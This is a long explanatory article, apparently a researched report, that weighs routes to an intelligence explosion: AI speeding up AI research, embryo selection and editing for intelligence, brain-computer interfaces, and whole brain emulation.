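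One estimate of r divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. A study of language models found that efficiency tripled every year. The leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort roughly tripled too. That puts r at about the threshold of 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale of AI capability. On past evidence, one extra ECI point requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if that point also makes research about 15% more productive.

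AI probably does not yet speed up AI research enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's engineers reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, whereas studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit. Anthropic's models gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

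This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ widely. The table keeps growth in research effort at threefold a year and changes only that estimate:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
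| 3-fold (pretraining, main estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. If the engineers were really only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, too little in every row. Research effort may also have grown faster than the table assumes, which would mean a lower r, because the same progress would have taken more effort. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

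Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote an earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for the research organisation Forethought. Cunningham and colleagues cite it, along with a 2024 survey of several kinds of software, as evidence that better algorithms alone do not speed up later discoveries enough to cause an intelligence explosion, which would have to come from AI doing the research.

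The gain per point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% figure is also an average over a period that began when the tools were barely useful, so the latest models may add more.

### The shortage of computing power for experiments

The main objection to runaway improvement in AI software is that experiments need chips. A company can run thousands of copies of an automated researcher, but the copies add no hardware and use some that experiments need. Experiments already take up most research computing. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models.

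The strength of the objection depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. Suppose the two start out equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. Research output rises about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2, and tenfold if it is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could take it past double.

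Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model implied that labour can readily replace computing power, but a second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that it cannot. They could not determine from the data which model was right.

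The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough for testing ideas. If they are, better algorithms relieve the shortage of computing power, because researchers can run three experiments in place of one when each needs a third of the computation. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more computation as those models grow. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithmic improvements had helped large models much more than small ones, which supports this worry. Some of the gains may appear only if training runs keep growing.

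One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. In the NanoGPT contest, people spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so an AI with better judgement could get more out of the same chips. When OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. That suggests labour can replace a fair amount of computing power at present levels, but it is little evidence of what a hundredfold increase in labour would do.

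Another reply is that capable AI earns money that can be spent on more chips. That loop is real but slower, because it requires building data centres. Developers cancelled at least 20 such projects in America in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following twelve months, according to Infobae. It was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could settle the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing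 power, though this would be expensive.

### Research without people

No company has shown that the loop can run on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by assisting people, and that its fully autonomous work still contributes less. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's growing reliance on AI in its own research points towards a system that designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic has not reached that stage and does not consider it inevitable, but thinks it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that such a system will exist by the end of 2028.

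Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is uncertain whether the acceleration will compound, because a twofold speed-up that AI has already delivered need not lead to another.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI's acceleration of AI research might stop. AI may greatly improve some parts of training but not others, and the unimproved parts would then make up most of the cost. There is also a limit to how much some parts can improve. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

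They also think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate just in areas where results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as coding and mathematics, than in all areas. This could transform software but do much less for biology, where testing an idea can take years.

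## Raising human intelligence by selecting and editing embryos

Genetic enhancement would improve the people who do research instead of the machines they use. One method is embryo selection, in which parents choose one of several embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The other is germline editing, in which scientists change the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, and later generations inherit the change. Companies already sell embryo selection for predicted intelligence, but the published experiments in editing human embryos concern single genes linked to disease or early development.

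### How an embryo gets its score

Thousands of common differences in people's DNA, called genetic variants, influence intelligence, almost all of them very slightly. Researchers look for these variants with genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A person can carry zero, one or two copies of a variant, and researchers estimate how much the average test result changes with each copy.

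A polygenic score adds up these estimates. If x₁ is the number of copies a person carries at the first variant and b₁ is the estimated effect of one copy, then

score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

and so on through perhaps a million variants. Two copies of a version worth +0.02 points and one copy of another worth −0.01 together contribute 0.03 points. Researchers usually shrink the raw estimates first, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together and part of every estimate is chance.

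To score an embryo, a clinic removes a few cells five to seven days after fertilisation. According to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, the cells come from the trophectoderm, the outer layer that later forms the placenta, and software often combines the embryo's genetic data with the parents' genomes. The testing company ranks the embryos by score, and the parents decide which one to transfer to the womb.

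### The expected gain

Compared with picking an embryo at random, picking the one with the highest score gives an average gain of

i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2) IQ points.

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average of 100. R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the polygenic score predicts. The formula halves R² because the embryos are siblings, and the polygenic score varies about half as much among siblings as in the population, measured by variance. The term i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

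Using a polygenic score with an R² of 0.05 to select the best of ten embryos gives an expected gain of 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points. The expected gain is 5.2 points with an R² of 0.10 and 11.5 points with an R² of 0.5.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2014), is the best-known analysis of the idea and also gives the figure of 11.5. This is a ceiling, reached only if simple additive genetic effects explain half of the variance in IQ and the score captures all of them. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern assumed that the common variants in standard genome studies explain a third of the variance, and calculated an upper bound of 9 points.

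### Why most parents would gain less

A score can predict well among strangers for reasons that don't help in choosing between siblings. Some variants are more common in prosperous groups, or in parents who give their children a better education, and researchers running a genome study can mistake these advantages for effects of the child's own DNA. Siblings share parents and a social background, so companies need to test a score within families by checking whether the sibling with the higher score does better, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains.

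Genetic scores can lose much of their predictive power when used to compare siblings. Emily Merchant, a critic of the technology at UC Davis, points out that the latest score for educational attainment explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. If a genetic score for IQ lost as much, the gain from selecting among ten embryos would fall from 6.3 IQ points to 3.7.

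Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. A typical IVF cycle yields 10 to 20 eggs, and only a few of them become embryos that survive to the fifth or sixth day, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. With three embryos, i(n) is 0.85, so the gain is only a little more than half as large as with ten. The best-scoring embryo may also fail to implant, and the parents must then use the next-best one.

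Ancestry also affects how well the scores predict, because most participants in the genome studies have been of European descent. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* notes that scores predict best in populations similar to the one originally studied. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour.

According to *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, an interview with Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-screening company Herasight, most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. A couple who choose an embryo with a lower predicted IQ because it has a lower risk of heart disease or depression get a smaller IQ gain than the formula predicts.

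### What the companies have shown

In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues made the first thorough estimate of how much embryo selection could raise IQ and height. They calculated that selecting embryos by the genetic scores available then would add about 2.5 IQ points, or about 2.5 cm of height, with wide uncertainty for any one child. They also checked the height scores against large families with grown children. In most of these families, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

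Polygenic scores have improved since then. Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus sell polygenic embryo selection (Live Science, 2026). Herasight reports that its intelligence score explains 16.4% of the variance among unrelated people on a short reasoning test. In 4,642 pairs of siblings, the effect was only about 12% weaker than among unrelated people.

These results imply a gain of about 5.8 points from ten embryos. The test has just 13 questions, so Herasight also corrects for noise in people's results, which raises the estimated gain to about 7.3 points. The correction is reasonable because genes affect a person's ability, not their luck on a short test, but the higher figure depends on estimating the noise well. In a sample of American children, the score kept 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans. Herasight considers the full recipe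 for its score a trade secret and has not published it, so outsiders cannot verify the 16.4%.

Supporters and critics of embryo selection give similar estimates of the gain. *How to Make Superbabies*, an essay in favour of enhancement, puts it at about 6 IQ points when selecting from ten embryos, 10.5 from a hundred and only 11.5 from two hundred. A critical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, also gives about 6 points for ten embryos, but as the best case. The two sides disagree mainly about whether such a gain is worth having and whether companies describe it fairly.

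How a company presents the result matters even more for diseases. The same critical essay cites studies in which choosing the lowest-risk embryo cut the relative risk of some diseases by close to 50%, while only avoiding the highest-risk embryos cut it by less than 10%. Halving a 2% risk lowers it by one percentage point, and 98 children in 100 would have been healthy without selection. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Nucleus chief executive Kian Sadeghi, tested disease scores among relatives. Success in those tests would not be evidence that a score for intelligence works.

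A 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, lists several professional societies that have warned that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinics. Another 2026 study, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, advised against using it alone, partly because nobody has established its long-term effects on children's health.

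### Several generations in the laboratory

One round of selection among siblings cannot take a family far beyond its existing range. Iterated embryo selection, which Shulman first described in 2009, is meant to remove that limit. In the procedure quoted in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), scientists would score a batch of embryos and keep the best, turn stem cells from those embryos into eggs and sperm within about six months, cross them to make new embryos, and repeat the process, with nobody born until the last round.

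Shulman and Bostrom estimated the maximum gains:

| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | under 65 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | under 130 |

The figures for repeated selection are upper limits because each round reduces the genetic variation available to the next. They also assume a score that predicts perfectly. With an R² of 0.10, five rounds at 5.2 points each would give at most 26 points, and probably less, since the score becomes less accurate as repeated crossing separates the variants it is based on from the ones that cause the effect.

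A gain of 130 points is hard to interpret because IQ ranks people against one another, and on a normal distribution nobody among the roughly 100 billion people ever born would be expected to score 130 points above average. The table also applies a statistical model to people unlike any who have existed, and the model might not correctly predict their intelligence or health.

Iterated selection would also weaken the genetic tie to their children that many parents seek through IVF. To avoid inbreeding, scientists would have to start with many donors or use some of the selection to remove harmful variants. The resulting children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

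According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs entirely in the laboratory and bred healthy pups from them. Doing the same with human cells has proved harder. In 2024 a team at Kyoto University produced large numbers of the early cells that develop into eggs and sperm, but these had not gone through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes.

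In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different method, placing the nuclei of skin cells in donated eggs and inducing the eggs to discard half the chromosomes. Of 82 such eggs, about 9% developed into six-day embryos after fertilisation, all with abnormal chromosomes. Even a perfected version would need a donated egg for every embryo, so it would not produce the many embryos that iterated selection requires.

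Laboratory-made eggs would also help ordinary selection, because a couple choosing from a hundred embryos could expect a gain about 60% larger than with ten. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Anomaly calls the technique a priority because the small number of embryos per cycle limits the benefit of even an accurate score.

### Editing human embryos

Selection can only choose among genetic variants the parents already carry, while editing could add others. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. He Jiankui had used the tool CRISPR-Cas9 to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* reports that the technology was then too new for anyone to know whether it was safe, and that He Jiankui spent three years in prison.

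Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. Early human embryos repair these breaks badly and often lose part or all of a chromosome. Base editing, which the Harvard chemist David Liu and colleagues introduced in 2016, nicks only one strand and changes a single DNA letter.

Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University compared the two methods in *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected base editors into one-cell embryos and later sequenced individual cells. One edit, to the gene PCSK9, stops production of a protein that raises cholesterol. The other, to the paired genes HBG1 and HBG2, keeps adults producing the fetal form of haemoglobin, which eases sickle cell disease.

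| What the team measured | Result |
|---|---|
| PCSK9 edits, with the editor injected as a protein | both copies in 61% of 77 cells, one copy in 23%, neither in 16% |
| Development after injection of the protein | 8 of 25 embryos got past the early cell divisions |
| Development after injection of RNA that encodes the protein | none of 19 embryos did |
| Embryos with a mixture of differently edited cells | 7 of 9 |
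| Unintended edits with the HBG editor | at 11 of 14 suspected sites |
| Unintended edits with the PCSK9 editor | at one site, in under 1% of the DNA |

Such mixtures, called mosaicism, are a serious problem for a clinic because a sample from the embryo's outer layer might show a successful edit that the cells of the future child lack. By the time of most injections, the embryo had already copied its chromosomes, so the editor had four copies of PCSK9 to change and often missed some. Jerabek and colleagues think editing within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, before the DNA is copied, could avoid mosaicism.

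Their June preprint reported no large deletions at the target sites after base editing. The version published in *Nature* that September did report large chromosomal deletions, though far fewer than with Cas9, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Egli concluded that the method is not yet safe for making babies. Jerabek said in IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026) that the team's goal was to understand DNA repair, not to develop a way of modifying embryos.

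### From one gene to thousands

Even a safe method for correcting one disease gene would do little to raise intelligence. Changing a single DNA letter can completely disable the PCSK9 gene, but no known common variant has a comparably large effect on IQ. The largest effect in a 2015 genome study was about half an IQ point, according to Gwern. A gain of 15 points would take about 30 edits of that size, and most variants have much smaller effects. Many embryos already carry the favourable version of a given variant, so editing it in those embryos would add nothing.

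Scientists also often do not know which DNA letter to change. A variant may show up in a genome study only because people tend to inherit it along with a nearby one that affects intelligence. The first variant is still good enough for prediction, but editing it would have no effect on intelligence.

The chance that every edit succeeds also falls as the number of edits grows. If each edit succeeded in 99% of attempts, independently of the others, 100 edits would all succeed in about 37% of embryos and 1,000 edits in about 0.004%. At the 61% success rate that the Columbia team achieved for editing both copies of PCSK9, even ten edits would all succeed in fewer than 1% of cells. Anomaly expects editing at many sites to be "quite a few years away".

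Scientists could get round this by editing stem cells in a dish, discarding the failures and making eggs or sperm from the rest. They could then correct mistakes before an embryo existed. Bostrom's idea of genetic "spell-checking", which *SRG 4* describes as removing the mutations that everyone carries, would also need a great many edits and might depend on the same method. Both have to wait until eggs and sperm can be made in the laboratory.

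### The editing companies and US law

Several startups want to bring embryo editing closer to clinical use anyway. Cathy Tie founded Origin Genomics in New York after an earlier company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026. Origin's scientists extract stem cells from embryos donated by families with inherited disorders, and use the cells to test which gene editors can correct the mutations. In its launch statement, Origin described itself as solely a research company. Preventive, in San Francisco, is also working on embryo editing. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington has estimated that the procedure could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for living patients often cost millions.

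United States law prohibits starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider a trial. Tie hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the ban. R. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules.

Selection is already a safer option than editing for most couples who carry a disease gene, because they can test their embryos and transfer one without the mutation. Editing would mainly help people who have few or no healthy embryos. One couple working with Origin, who want to avoid passing on a hereditary cancer syndrome, obtained a single healthy embryo after several rounds of IVF and lost the pregnancy.

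### A feedback loop that takes a generation

A child from an embryo chosen in December 2026 would turn 18 in 2045, the year for which Kurzweil predicted the singularity, and might begin to improve the technology as an independent researcher in the 2050s. Iterated selection would fit several generations of breeding into a few years, but the last generation would still have to grow up. Until such children become researchers, existing people and machines will have to improve polygenic scores through larger genome studies, better tests and better software.

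Embryo selection would also affect few people, because it depends on IVF, which accounted for about 96,000 US births in 2023, or 2.6% of the total. If selection had raised the IQ of every one of those children by 7 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would have risen from about 0.13% to 0.57%. That would have added roughly 400 such children to the 5,000 or so born in the whole country that year, an increase of about 8%. It would take a generation for them to grow up and start doing research.

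Selecting and editing embryos would raise intelligence too slowly and by too little for an intelligence explosion, but it may still be worthwhile. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the non-profit Berkeley Genomics Project, has argued that humanity needs many more people who can solve very hard problems, including how to make AI safe. The project, which says it seeks "safe, accessible, and powerful" genetic engineering, gathered about 100 scientists, investors and prospective parents in Berkeley in June 2025.

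The argument that enhanced children could help with the transition to advanced AI is strongest if advanced AI takes several decades, or if governments slow it down. If AI overtakes human researchers within a few years, the children will not grow up in time to help. The benefits to the children and the objections to enhancing them do not depend on that timing.

Katie Hasson, who runs a watchdog group, fears a future of "mass-produced, genetically engineered humans". Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, suspects that companies talk about disease while their real business is improving babies. Tie denies this. Others worry that only the rich will be able to buy advantages for their children. The current scores would add a second inequality because they work best for people of European ancestry. Critics also worry about the field's associations. Participants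 told Undark that a blogger known for promoting race science attended the Berkeley meeting.

Tie replies that if editing can be proved safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it, because it could spare so many people from inherited disease. That argument is much stronger for preventing a fatal childhood disorder than for adding a few IQ points. An editing error could harm a child who would otherwise have been healthy, and that child's descendants could inherit the error, whereas selection doesn't change the chosen embryo's DNA.

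## Connecting brains to computers

A brain-computer interface records from or stimulates the brain to exchange signals with a computer. If such a device could make people more intelligent, it could help adults who are already scientists and engineers. Embryo selection would take longer because the children would have to grow up first.

### Three versions of the claim

Vinge called the route through networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification" and wrote that it was already under way, mostly without its developers recognising it. This claim is loose, because even a search engine, which needs no surgery, amplifies intelligence in Vinge's sense.

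In a 2013 interview with Fortune, Kurzweil said that in the 2030s computerised devices the size of blood cells would travel into the brain and link it to the cloud (remote computers reached over the internet). The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, would then no longer be limited to the 300 million "pattern recognizers" he says it contains. In a 2024 talk quoted by NAB Amplify, he repeated the 2030s date and predicted that intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045. Nobody has built these devices.

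Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues for brain implants because he fears AI. He took the idea partly from the "neural lace" in Iain M. Banks's science fiction, according to Contrary Research. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reports that he sees medical uses as a stepping stone to the ultimate goal of "long-term symbiosis" with AI. In a presentation quoted by Verdict, he said that even if AI turns out to be benign, "we will be left behind", but that a fast enough interface would let people "go along for the ride".

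Musk thinks the problem is "mostly about the bandwidth", especially for output. According to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he compared a person's 10 bits per second with a computer's trillion. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. In August 2024, he predicted on the Lex Fridman Podcast that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years.

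### How an implant turns speech into text

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a paralysed person tries to speak or move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex still fire in much the same patterns, although the command never reaches the muscles. An implant records the spikes, and software uses them to work out what the person was trying to say or do.

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe the process in detail. At the University of California, Davis, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the speech area of the motor cortex of a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The system decodes his speech in four steps:

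1. The equipment measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and removes noise that the electrodes share.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, software counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal, which gives 512 numbers.
3. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the recent numbers into probabilities for the 39 sounds of American English and for silence.
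4. Language models find the most likely sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and a synthetic voice modelled on the man's own can read it out.

The researchers trained the network on sentences they had asked him to say, so they knew the intended words for each recording. They didn't need to understand how his brain represents words. The signals drift from day to day, so the network keeps retraining itself in the background.

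Writing knowledge into a brain is much harder because engineers have no such examples to learn from. To teach someone French, a device would have to change a vast number of connections between neurons, in a way that fits what that person already knows. Nobody knows which connections to change, and an electrode can't target specific ones because it stimulates whatever neurons are near it.

Sending sights or sounds into the brain is easier, since it already has regions that interpret them. Cochlear implants have restored hearing in this way for decades. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a human trial of a vision implant as "upcoming", after a preclinical test in a blind cat. Such an implant could change a blind person's life, but the recipient would still have to understand the pictures it delivered.

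### What the implants have achieved

The man in the UC Davis study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. Over nearly two years he communicated 1.96 million words, at an average of 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. Before the operation he managed 6.8 words per minute through expert interpreters and 6.3 with a mouse he moved with his head.

In tests with set sentences, the system got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud. It was faster but less accurate when he mouthed the words silently, getting 96.5% right at about 50 words per minute. His own conversations were harder to decode. He rated 53% of sentences completely correct, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% mostly correct. If errors were scattered at random across sentences averaging 11 words, getting 53% of sentences completely correct would correspond to getting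 roughly 94% of words right.

In a man with ALS who received the UC Davis system, more than 90% of the electrodes still detected neural spikes after 19 months. Another person with ALS used a simpler implant at home for about seven years, according to the 2026 review *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*. But the UC Davis system needs wires through the skin, a cart of computers and about 20 minutes of daily setup by a carer, and its results come from only one person.

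Neuralink's wireless implant sits in the skull and has about 1,000 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain. More than 30 people had received one by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, whose results can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Participants have typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

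Companies usually measure cursor control in bits per second. A person clicks on highlighted squares in a grid, and each correct click counts for more bits if the grid has more squares. On a 14-by-14 grid a correct click is worth about 7.6 bits, so the UC Davis participant's 2.9 bits per second amounts to about 23 correct clicks a minute. Neuralink reported a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, slightly above the 8 to 10 it gives for able-bodied people using a mouse.

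The hardware has been less dependable than the software. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that threads pulled out of the first Neuralink recipient's brain, leaving 10–15% of his electrodes working, and that 39% of the second recipient's electrodes worked. Software changes still brought the first recipient to 9.51 bits per second, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* Neuralink says that later fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and that its device has caused no serious adverse events.

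Synchron, another American company, implants its device without opening the skull. Surgeons pass a mesh of electrodes through the jugular vein to a blood vessel next to the motor cortex. Ten people used the first version to send messages, shop and bank online. In November 2026 the company paused recruitment for a trial of its second version because of a problem with the cable between the mesh and the implanted electronics, according to the Russian-language report *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026). Synchron says the fault did not endanger patients.

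Paradromics, based in Texas, implanted its device in its first long-term recipient in June 2026. By September she could use it to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone, according to Paradromics (2026). The company quoted three sentences that came out without errors, too few to estimate an error rate. It also reports that its electrodes have recorded stable signals in two sheep for more than four years.

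Other laboratories have decoded speech faster than 56 words per minute. The news summary *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) reports a speed of 78 words per minute for one system. The table compares these speeds with those of ordinary typing and speech, and converts them to bits at five characters per word and one bit per character. A character carries so little information because English is very predictable.

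| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Head-operated mouse (UC Davis participant) | 6 | 0.5 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | up to 40 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary typing | about 50 | 4 |
| UC Davis implant, at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Fastest speech implant in the news summary | 78 | 6.5 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation (Neuralink's target) | 140 | 12 |

Speech implants have therefore caught up with ordinary typing but not with talking. Delay matters too, since listeners notice even a short pause. Johnson reports in *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* that the UC Davis team has also converted brain signals directly into a voice with a delay of 10 milliseconds, and that a trained singer with ALS used the technique to sing a scale. Reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94%, but the team has not yet tested that improvement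 in real time.

A healthy person would currently communicate more slowly through a surgical implant than by speaking. Methods without surgery don't yet help either. Meta trained a decoder on nine volunteers, who had to type about 22,000 sentences while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields.

### Whether bandwidth is the problem

Bostrom doubted that implants could improve much on eyes, ears and hands. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that the human retina transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the visual cortex is well adapted to interpreting this data. Even in the UC Davis study, Card and colleagues found that the participant selected large squares at a higher rate by looking at them (2.6 bits per second) than by using his implant (1.7), although the implant was much better for small squares.

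In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reached a similar conclusion from measurements of behaviour. They estimated that people express about 10 bits of information per second when they type, speak, play video games or solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second. They predicted that Musk would also communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

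Social Capital, an investment firm, uses the same two numbers to argue for implants, comparing the brain to a fibre-optic connection that can reply only through a dial-up modem. This would be a good argument if people formed thoughts much faster than they could say them, but faster output would help little if forming the thoughts takes most of the time.

According to MuskWiki's *Human–AI symbiosis*, Elon Musk says that a person communicates less than one bit per second averaged over a day. Conversation runs at about 12 bits per second, so people already leave most of their capacity for output unused.

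In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski (2025) argued that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the fast, unconscious control of the body, such as the muscle adjustments that keep a person standing. This is a fair criticism of the figure as a measure of the whole brain, and an implant might use such signals to control a robotic hand with many joints. It supports Musk's argument less, because people don't use the reflexes that keep them upright to design machines.

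Faster output would also save little time in research. A 200-word instruction to an AI agent takes four minutes to type at 50 words per minute, and less than a minute and a half to say aloud. If the agent then works for several hours, even sending the instruction instantly would barely shorten the job.

The measured speeds are not approaching Musk's forecast either. Neuralink's record rose by 19% between July 2024 and October 2026. At that pace it would double about every nine years, but to reach a megabit per second by August 2029 it would have to double about every two months. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a benchmark of more than 200 bits per second, measured in sheep. The company played the sheep coded sequences of tones and decoded the tones from the part of the brain that processes sound. This is a good test of the electrodes, but it doesn't measure how fast a person can produce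 ideas.

### Adding processing power

Defenders of this route can accept all of this and reply that future devices will do some of the thinking. A chip might hold more items in working memory than a brain can, or check each step of a proof while the user forms the next. Kurzweil's extra neocortex is one such idea, and a limit on output would not rule it out.

A small experiment has come closer to this than the speech implants have. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They used software to identify the firing patterns that accompanied successful memories in each patient, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. Short-term recall improved by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the device may have only restored a lost ability. The researchers did not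 test reasoning.

To show that an implant adds to intelligence, researchers could give new, difficult problems to four randomly assigned groups: people working alone, people using an AI through a screen and voice, people using the same AI through an implant, and the AI by itself. If the implant group did better than the screen group, the connection would be useful. The implant group would also have to do better than the AI alone, because otherwise people might just be passing on its answers. Testing the implant group again with the device switched off would show whether their own reasoning had changed.

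Few surgeons would operate on healthy volunteers for such a trial, but a smaller version is possible now. Some Neuralink recipients have spinal injuries and can still speak, so they could work with an AI on the same problems, using the implant on some days and their voice on others.

No implant is known to have raised a healthy person's reasoning above normal, and the trials by Neuralink, Synchron, Paradromics and UC Davis were not designed to do so. The feedback loop would also require people with implants to design better implants sooner than they could have without their own. At present, developers get help from AI instead. Neuralink set its 2026 record with decoders it trained on 50,000 hours of brain recordings, and UC Davis improved its accuracy by switching to a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models.

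## Emulating a whole brain in software

Whole brain emulation would copy a brain's workings in software, so that all of the thinking happens in a computer, whereas a brain implant leaves most of it to living tissue. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of a fruit fly's nervous system and built models that correctly predict some of the fly's reactions. Nobody has yet emulated an animal's brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

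### What copied researchers could do

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom described the basic plan, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They wrote that copyable brains could have an immense economic impact. The economist Robin Hanson had argued since the 1990s that once an emulation of one skilled worker existed, the workforce could grow as fast as factories could build computers to run more copies.

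A laboratory that emulated one good chip designer could start a thousand copies the same day, since the copies wouldn't need to grow up or be trained. On hardware that ran them at ten times human speed, they would finish a year's design work in about five weeks. If they designed the chips they ran on, their work could make them faster and allow more copies to run.

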